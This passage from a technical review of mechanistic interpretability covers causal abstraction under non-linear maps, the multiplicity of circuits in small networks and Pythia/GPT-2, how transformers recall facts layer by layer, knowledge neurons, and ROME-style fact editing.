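Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps make causal abstraction trivial again. Their theorem covers interventions that use values from other inputs, as activation patching does, and it has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs always produce different states at every layer.
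- At every layer, for each possible output, some state produces that output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. Because each state identifies the input it came from, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the values of the algorithm's variables. After a patch, the inverse map can send the new combination of values to a state that produces the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to map different inputs to different states and be able to produce each output.

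The last assumption limits the theorem to algorithms for a task the network already solves, so the theorem does not show that any network implements any algorithm. The result is still a problem for researchers, who usually want to know which of several methods a successful network uses. If the other assumptions hold, a network that checks a list for duplicates by sorting it would also count as comparing every pair of entries.

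In experiments that go further than the theorem, Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable for the order of the names. With their most flexible maps, which were reversible neural networks, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random parameters, which cannot do the task. It was also high in the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which had never learned the task. In such cases the map must be performing the computation that the experimenter attributes to the model.

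Flexible maps also eliminated a finding about where information is located. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, linear maps matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much worse in the third, which suggested that the two comparisons were no longer separately available there. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. However, accuracy stayed near 50% under all maps for one algorithm, which first copied the whole first object and then computed the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough to find an alignment that exists.

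The non-linear representation dilemma is a problem in choosing how to map a network's activations to an algorithm's variables. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if the maps are unrestricted, a perfect match is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

### Which maps to trust

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance, as expected if the map was detecting something the model had learned. Geiger and colleagues say that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to represent the board non-linearly until Neel Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation. But small recurrent networks do use non-linear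 codes, so the restriction is an assumption about a particular kind of network. Even a linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself.

Another response is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. In the same Pythia model, an eight-layer reversible network used as the map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later. So training makes the algorithm easier to find, which is informative even if a perfect alignment always exists. It is hard to say how much added complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations faced the same question years earlier and never settled it.

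Researchers can also test a map on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. If the map had captured how the model represents the order of names, it should have worked on the new names too. This test seems the most useful, because a map can fail it and it does not require deciding in advance what form representations take. However, a flexible map fitted on enough names might pass by learning the whole task itself. Fitting the same kind of map to a network with random parameters would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

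Geiger and colleagues also rely on generalisation, but they use it to judge whether an algorithm is a good explanation of a network, rather than whether the network implements it. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a very contrived map, because the map gives perfect control over the algorithm's variables, but they think such a map fails to provide a good explanation. For example, if a child judges pairs of shapes and faces by the simple algorithm, she should also be able to judge pairs of arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell them apart. They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as a question about prices in a different currency.

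Whether to call the contrived cases implementation is partly a choice of words. But a definition under which a random network can pass the usual test does little to help someone who wants to know what training has produced, so in practice the test has to include generalisation.

The algorithm that matches a network perfectly may not be the best explanation of it. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for two pairs, except that it treats one particular pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm with this exception written in would match the network perfectly. The simpler algorithm, without the exception, describes the network slightly inaccurately, but it lets a researcher say that the network has misjudged the pair and explain why its answer is then wrong. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may also predict new cases better.

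### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Ambiguity has other sources besides complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron that adds its two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if the cut-off between false and true is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. The readings of all the neurons in a circuit have to fit together, which rules out many combinations,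 but the circuits still had an average of 536 consistent readings each.

Starting from candidate algorithms and searching for them in the network did not identify a unique one. XOR can be built from simple gates in 56 ways within this network's depth. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them and found both in the network, with 159 different placements that had perfect interchange accuracy.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

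These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm in different neurons, and they count two circuits separately even if the only difference is an extra connection that has no effect. XOR also has only four inputs, so there is little behaviour to test an explanation against. A language model handles far more varied inputs, although it also has far more parts. The result still shows that perfect scores on the usual tests cannot by themselves identify one algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

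### Directions that work only when patched

Even a linear map can give misleading results. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that arises when researchers patch one direction in activation space instead of a whole layer.

Suppose a layer has a coordinate u that is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but that no later computation uses. Another coordinate, w, does affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. A researcher takes an input with state (−1, 0) and patches in the value from an input with state (1, 0) along the diagonal between the two axes. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 1). Because w is now 1, the patch activates a dormant pathway and changes the output. This seems to show that the model uses the diagonal direction to tell the two kinds of input apart, although neither coordinate normally carries that information to the output. Distributed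 alignment search could find such a direction, because it is trained to find directions where patching changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

In a reply defending distributed alignment search, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that such a direction still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think this settles the dispute once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is a large concession. A direction that controls the output through a dormant pathway does not explain how the model produced its output before anyone intervened, which is what researchers usually mean by a mechanism. Researchers can test for the illusion by checking whether the part of the direction that affects the output also varies on ordinary inputs.

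### Whether circuits in language models agree

Researchers cannot enumerate the circuits of a language model, but they can repeat the search for circuits under different conditions, and the results vary a lot. In a second paper from 2025, Méloux and two colleagues found that the scores many automatic methods use to pick connections differ greatly between inputs. Franco and others reported in 2026 that the circuits for single prompts in the indirect-object task fall into families that depend on the sentence template.

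In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such differences mean that the model computes differently. They had five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy the next token of a repeated sequence, as induction heads do. The sequences covered four bands of token frequency, from common to rarer, plus a mixed condition. An automatic method then removed every connection whose value could be swapped for its value from a corrupted prompt with little change in the output. Three runs per condition for each model produced 75 circuits.

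The circuits looked different, with two circuits from different bands sharing on average 37% of their combined connections in the largest model. But two circuits from the same band shared only 38%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search. Connections found in only one band's circuits helped on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered 99% of the full circuits' performance, and heads with the induction pattern were concentrated among the connections that all conditions shared.

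Makou and colleagues conclude that the method samples from many interchangeable circuits for one mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests distinguished the two. In a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, they again found different circuits that worked across bands.

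They found that a common way of scoring circuits hides such differences. When scoring a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any part that belongs to it, including those the search rejected, so the circuit can look faithful because of connections it does not contain. In the largest model, this practice raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

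Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices instead of the input and got a less reassuring result. The study again used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, and combined published options for the search method, the kind of ablation, the evaluation metric and four other settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Mahale summarized each circuit in a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was. Pairs of these combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. In the most common statement, the early layers mattered most, and in the next most common, the late layers did.

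Much of this comes from differences in circuit size. When the circuits were the same size and only the layers were compared, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The circuits therefore contain some information about where the behaviour arises, but two competent researchers could still easily give different answers.

Mahale also disputes that the circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because a third of the circuits had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections and were right about half the time, so they hardly had a working mechanism to share. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their kappa depends on whether they fail on the same few examples,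 and two circuits could get their right answers in the same way but fail for unrelated reasons.

The same correction weakens one result that favors a shared mechanism. Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were right 88–96% of the time on average, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The tests in which connections from one band help on another are better evidence for a shared mechanism.

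The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and compared circuits that mostly did the task well, while Mahale included very small circuits and many methods on one task in one model. Both found that the list of connections from a single search is unreliable. The findings that survive repetition are coarser, such as the role of induction heads in copying, or the program shared by small transformers with different connections. Nobody has shown that this holds for more complicated behaviour, or for models much larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

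### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Scientists sometimes accept more than one explanation of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different basic entities but make the same predictions. Whether it matters that a network has more than one explanation depends on how someone wants to use the explanation.

If the goal is prediction, rival explanations do no harm as long as they give the same predictions for new inputs, and where they differ, an experiment can decide between them. The bracket circuit in the sparse code model, for example, led to a correct prediction about long lists. For control, an intervention only has to work reliably and without side effects, and several may do so. Activating a dormant pathway is riskier than it first appears, because the patch puts the model into a state that ordinary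 inputs never produced, and the model's behaviour on other tasks may change in ways nobody has tested.

Understanding how a model normally reaches its answers requires more evidence, but researchers don't necessarily have to narrow the explanation to a single circuit. They can repeat the search, discard whatever appears only once, and report what the adequate explanations have in common. If two of these explanations involve incompatible algorithms, researchers should report that the evidence does not yet distinguish between them.

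Ambiguity about which circuit a model implements is most serious when the claim is that the model does not use some information. Suppose an auditor finds a faithful circuit for a model's loan decisions, and no part of it represents the applicant's sex. Another circuit might be just as faithful and include such a part. To support the claim that the model does not use sex, the auditor would have to change the information about sex in the full model and show that the decisions stay the same.

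## How a fact is recalled from layer to layer

Studies of factual recall usually describe a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, city, Seattle). The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. "Seattle" is not in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's parameters. The model also has to combine the subject and the relation, which start at different positions, and only attention can move information between positions.

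### Three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed that this happens in three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many properties of the subject to the stream at its last token, "Needle".
2. Attention brings the relation to the final position.
3. Heads in later layers attend from the final position to "Needle" and extract the property that fits the relation.

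The first step cannot be selective in this prompt. The word "city" comes after "Needle", so nothing computed at "Needle" can depend on it, and the early layers can only collect properties that might be needed.

Geva and colleagues tested the account on the 28-layer GPT-J and a 48-layer GPT-2, using about 1,200 correctly completed prompts for each. To find out at which layers information reaches the final position, they blocked that position's attention to chosen tokens by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time because information can also travel indirectly through other positions. Blocking attention to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the layers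 where this mattered were earlier. This order was the same whether the sentence mentioned the subject or the relation first.

They then used the logit lens to read the top 50 tokens from the stream at the subject's last token. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Leaving out common words, the share of tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share was about 4% for tokens read from the average of the subject's token embeddings in GPT-2. Zeroing the outputs of early feed-forward layers, ten at a time, reduced the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

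For the third step, they checked whether the top token of an attention block's output at the final position was the model's answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads were not just copying the subject's most prominent property. When the heads received subject vectors from early layers instead, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

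The blocking results are the strongest part of this evidence, since they don't rely on the logit lens, which can mislead in early layers. The third step is less well supported, because attention did not produce the answer in this way for about a third of the prompts. Attention heads also store part of some associations in their own parameters, in addition to moving facts supplied by feed-forward layers. In 30% of GPT-2's extractions and 39% of GPT-J's, the output-value matrices of at least one head linked a subject token to the answer by themselves.

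The roles of attention and feed-forward layers may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-style models, but finds that attention matters more than feed-forward layers in models based on Qwen.

### Causal tracing

An earlier method, causal tracing, looks for states that can bring back a lost answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran the model three times on each prompt:

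1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but set the state at one layer and one position to its clean value. The layers above then compute as usual.

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect of the noise is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the indirect effect of the restored state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position shows how much restoring each state raises the probability of "Seattle".

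Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. The map had two strong regions. One was at the final position in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the answer has to be there by then. The other was at the subject's last token in the middle layers, where restoring the stream at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6 points.

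The vector restored at layer 15 includes everything that lower layers have added, so a peak there does not mean that layer 15 supplies the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the restoration while keeping that token's feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. They saw no such change when they did the same with the attention outputs. So the subject's early vector has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can bring back the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts about the subject, and conjectured that any one of them could hold a given fact.

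The map does not establish that conclusion. The noise hides both the landmark's identity and its properties, so restoring a state that identified the Space Needle but contained no information about Seattle could still bring back the answer if later heads looked up the city. Some of the heads that Geva and colleagues examined seem able to do this. The experiment with fixed outputs shows that the feed-forward layers contribute something essential, but not whether it is the city or a clearer representation of the subject.

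Like other patching experiments, causal tracing also misses parts of the model that respond only to the words both runs share (here, "is in the city of"), even if those parts contribute a lot to the answer. Trying to edit a fact at the places causal tracing identifies is a separate test of whether the fact is stored there.

### Several weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked at both sources of information, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split its contribution to a logit into an amount from the subject's tokens and an amount from the relation's tokens. They found four kinds of contribution at the final position:

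| Part | Main source | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | subject | properties of the subject, whether or not the prompt asks for them |
| Relation heads | relation | many possible answers to the relation |
| Mixed heads | both | both of the above, with an advantage for the correct answer |
| Feed-forward layers | not established | many possible answers to the relation |

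Suppose that, for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject heads raise the logits of "Italy" and "Rome" by 2 each, and the relation heads raise those of "Italy" and "Spain" by 2 each. If these were the only three tokens, the subject heads alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with "Rome", and the relation heads alone would tie it with "Spain" at 47%. Together, the two groups would give "Italy" 79%.

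This changes the third step of the earlier account, in which the relation determines what a head extracts. Some subject heads extract the same property regardless of the relation in the prompt. For example, one of them still raises the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The two accounts are partly compatible, because the relation can influence such heads indirectly by changing how strongly they attend to the subject. But much of the selection happens only when the contributions are summed.

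Chughtai and colleagues think researchers can easily miss this if they measure only the difference between two logits. In the example, the relation heads raise "Italy" and "Spain" equally, so their effect cancels out of the difference. The same objection applies to the circuit for indirect objects, which explains why GPT-2 gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John" but not why it outputs a name at all.

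The dataset was small and written by hand, and the model counted as correct if the answer was among its top ten tokens. This rule allows prompts where the contributions did not add up to make the answer the top token. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, so the clean separation may not hold there.

### Relations that are nearly linear

One can also ignore the individual heads and ask how the subject's vector as a whole determines the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map per relation can stand in for this computation:

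o ≈ βWs + b

Here, s is the stream at the subject's last token in an intermediate layer, and o is the final state from which the model reads the answer. W is the average of ∂o/∂s over eight example prompts for the relation, and b is the average of what remains. The constant β, set once per model, corrects for W's tendency to underestimate changes in o. The Jacobian lens later used the same kind of derivative, but averaged it over general text instead of examples of one relation.

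The tests covered 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and used only subjects for which the model itself gave the right answer. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the model more than 60% of the time. Applying a map to the subject's token embeddings worked much worse, which fits the idea that early layers have to add the relevant properties first.

The map can also be inverted. Miles Davis played the trumpet and Cat Stevens the guitar. If o is the final state for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". The experiments used an approximate inverse and left out β. Such edits could control the model's output, which is better evidence than a good fit alone.

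Other relations did not fit. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method tested matched the model more than 6% of the time, even though the model could name the executive of every company in the test. The model may need more nonlinear computation to get from the company to the person.

Attention heads may explain why the linear map works for some relations, because a head is linear in what it copies once its attention weights are fixed. Chughtai and colleagues could read properties such as a person's sport by applying a subject head's output-value matrix directly to the subject's vector. However, a linear map from s to o shows only that the combined effect of the layers in between is nearly linear for the subjects tested, and the layers themselves may still compute nonlinearly. Since the map fits some relations and not others, the model probably doesn't recall every fact the same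 way.

### When one lookup depends on another

Some questions need two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify John Lennon and then retrieve Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, as Texas was in the prompt about Dallas.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied such questions in six Llama and Pythia models. To find out what a stream vector represents, they copied it into a second prompt, designed to elicit short descriptions of people and things, and checked what the model described. They recovered the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, mostly from early layers. The final answer appeared at the last position of the question, generally in later layers. Tests that included blocking attention indicated that information usually moved from "Imagine" to the last position in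 the middle layers.

They then compared correct answers with failures in which the model could recall each fact separately but could not answer the combined question. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average for correct answers and 11.9 for incorrect ones. A late first lookup leaves fewer layers for the second, and those layers may not hold the fact that the second lookup needs.

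To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer, and let the forward pass continue, so that the vector went through the layers in between again. This technique, called back-patching, produced the right answer in 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

These percentages are generous, because a failure counted as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has almost 500 combinations, and some might succeed for unrelated reasons. The successful combinations clustered in particular layers, which is some evidence against this. The direct evidence on timing is mixed. In four of the six models the bridge entity appeared later in the failures, but in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. The bridge entity appearing too late is probably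 one of several causes of failure.

The last step also looked different from GPT-2's. When Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the predicted token was the top token of a feed-forward layer in 68.5% of cases and of an attention block in 28.8%, almost the reverse of the earlier figures. Both the models and the questions had changed, so it is unclear which caused the difference.

Some correct answers do not need the bridge entity. A model may associate "Imagine" with Yoko Ono directly, or guess someone famous. Biran and colleagues therefore removed any question the model still answered correctly when they left out either the song or the word "performer". This removed about 8,000 to 12,000 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The filter can wrongly remove a question, because a model given "The spouse of Imagine is" might infer the missing relation and still go through Lennon. It can also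 wrongly keep a question if the model has memorised the answer to the complete question and does not go through him.

Chain of thought avoids the problem of depth here too, and Biran and colleagues expect it to work far better than back-patching. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result that also supports using an intermediate step. Its one-layer model is given pairs such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England" and has to infer the relation before it can answer for Marie Curie. If the model is trained to output the relation first, a small number of examples is enough for it to succeed. Without that step, its accuracy cannot exceed one third in this setting.

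### Whether lower layers know and upper layers reason

Findings like these have encouraged researchers to divide the network into simple stages. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), models store and recall facts in shallow layers, reason mainly in intermediate layers, and combine the results and select an answer in deep layers. Other work describes only two stages, with knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones.

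*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports the two-part version by comparing each layer's activations when a model answers quickly and when it reasons first. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, activations were similar in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. The paper infers that the lower layers retrieve knowledge in both modes and that the higher layers add reasoning when the model reasons first. But almost any change to a prompt could produce this pattern, because each layer works on the differences that earlier layers pass on. Similar activations also don't show that a layer is retrieving facts.

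Removing layers is a more direct test. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), deleting middle or deep layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This shows that the later layers matter for the task, but not that they specialise in reasoning, because a solution runs over many tokens and a small loss of quality at each one can add up to a wrong answer.

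An earlier study concluded that reasoning tasks need more layers than factual ones, but it relied on the cosine score that Hinostroza and colleagues found unreliable. Removing layers according to their own ranking did much less damage on HellaSwag, which the earlier study had counted as a reasoning task. The choice of task also matters, since completing an everyday sentence and solving a mathematics problem are both called reasoning but have little else in common.

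Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, sorted 24 benchmarks into two groups by whether most of their questions call mainly for facts or for reasoning. In the first four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of the stream's entries that were close to zero did not differ significantly between the groups. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every question substantially changed the ranking of the benchmarks, so the measure depends heavily on how a prompt ends.

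Wang and colleagues did find a difference between factual and reasoning questions when they trained linear classifiers to predict the correct option of multiple-choice questions from the residual stream, before the model had answered. On two factual benchmarks, accuracy rose through the middle and late layers in all three models they tested. On two reasoning benchmarks, it stayed near the baseline in two of the models and rose modestly in the third. This is not the difference the division predicts, because the answers to factual questions became readable fairly late. However, choosing an option also requires comparing it with the others, so the experiment doesn't test recall alone. Wang and colleagues do not claim that any layer causes the difference.

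*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes, based mainly on Qwen3, that the layers at both ends of the network mostly preserve and route information about the input, while the middle layers combine and transform it. This would explain why deleting middle layers harms reasoning, but it conflicts with the idea of a single boundary between lower and upper layers.

The experiments on recall are also hard to reconcile with such a boundary. Many of the heads in GPT-2 whose parameters link subjects to answers are in the upper half of the network, so some knowledge is stored there. In the question about "Imagine", the early layers complete the first step of a two-step inference, and the later layers have to look up another fact. But back-patching suggests that early layers can retrieve some facts that later ones cannot, so a gradual difference between layers remains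 plausible.

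## Whether a fact has a location in the parameters

Recall draws on many layers, but each fact could still be stored in one small set of parameters, much as a database stores the capital of France in a single record. Changing those parameters would then change the model's answer to every question that depends on the fact, without affecting other facts. Two groups of researchers reported in 2021 and 2022 that they had found roughly this kind of storage in the feed-forward layers.

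### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express a fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation, P(αw) is the probability of "Dublin" when the activation is set to αw, and P′ is its rate of change. The integral works out to P(w) − P(0), so the score estimates how much probability the model would lose without the neuron.

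A neuron can score high because it responds to the wording, so Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored high for most wordings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact out of BERT's 36,864, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%.

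To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from these neurons' output weights and added eight times the new one's. The new answer became the top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they did the same to random neurons. The neurons clearly affect the answer, but it keeps most of its probability without them. The number of neurons is small by design, because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average for each relation fell between two and five.

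### ROME's change to one matrix

Meng and colleagues looked at a whole layer instead of single neurons. After causal tracing led them to the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether they could write a new fact there.

ROME changes only the layer's output matrix, called W₂ earlier and W here. Its key k is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations for a subject, and its value v = Wk is what the layer then writes to the stream. (Geva and colleagues instead gave each neuron its own key and value.) Suppose the columns of K are the keys the layer already handles, the columns of V are their values, and W is the matrix that minimises ‖WK − V‖². This is an assumption, since nobody trains a layer on such a list. Setting the derivative to zero gives

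WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but also maps a new key k\* exactly to a new value v\*. The constraint adds a term with an unknown vector Λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes VKᵀ. With C = KKᵀ, and Λ chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*, the result is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

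The difference v\* − Wk\* is what the layer has to add to its present output. C measures which neurons tend to be active, separately and together, in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its inverse directs the change towards combinations of neurons that other text seldom uses. The denominator scales the change so that k\* produces exactly v\*. The added matrix has rank one because it is a column times a row, so every input's output moves along the same direction. For another key k, the output changes by

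(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Suppose a layer has two neurons, k\* = (1, 1), and C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first neuron is more active overall. Then C⁻¹k\* = (0.25, 1). A subject that activates only the first neuron gets 0.25/1.25 = 20% of the change, and one that activates only the second gets 80%. If the update didn't use C, both would get 50%.

Meng and colleagues compute k\* by averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes. They use gradient descent to find v\*, the vector that makes the model output the new object when the layer writes it at that token. A penalty keeps predictions for prompts such as "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

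They tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they had assembled. An edit to the model succeeds if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction. For similar subjects, the old object should stay more probable. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
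|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister, so the edit did more than make the model repeat one sentence. The model still gave astronomy as the field of another physicist, Robert Millikan.

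MEMIT, a follow-up from later in 2022, can insert thousands of new facts by solving a similar least-squares problem for all of them at once and spreading the change over several layers.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

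These figures overstate the contrast somewhat. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found a similar contrast when they scored edits on paraphrases. When they tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

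Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. ROME's procedure makes this likely, because gradient descent runs through the rest of the model and can find a v\* strong enough to outweigh what the other layers write. The algebra also doesn't require the matrix to have held any facts before the edit. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to several matrices in Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, on the grounds that any linear map can serve as an associative memory.

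A successful edit therefore proves that the layer's input distinguishes the subject from others, and that a vector written there can change the answer. It does not prove that the old answer came from that layer, because an edit could also succeed at a layer that information about the subject only passes through.

Causal tracing still helped identify which token to edit. ROME worked best at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the early peak in causal effect, and on average its edits generalised best in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues accept this and conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions.

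### What an edit fails to change

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". Changing knowledge neurons shifted probabilities but had little effect on which answer was most probable. They concluded that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" (regularities in which words to produce) rather than knowledge.

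The grammar result doesn't quite establish this, because the same layers could store both facts and grammar. It does show that the search finds neurons that favour a word, whatever the reason. Better evidence comes from testing whether an edit carries over to other statements that should change with it.

Niu and colleagues required edits to work in both directions and for synonyms. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete a sentence about Rome with "Canada". If an edit changes what dentists do about a toothache, it should also change what they do about tooth pain. Edits made with ROME failed both tests. Meng and colleagues had already said that these edits work in only one direction. Other researchers have found that models trained on "A is B" often cannot infer "B is A", so the failure in the reverse direction may reflect how the unedited model stores facts.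 It would then be evidence against the model keeping a single record for both directions, but not against each direction having its own location.

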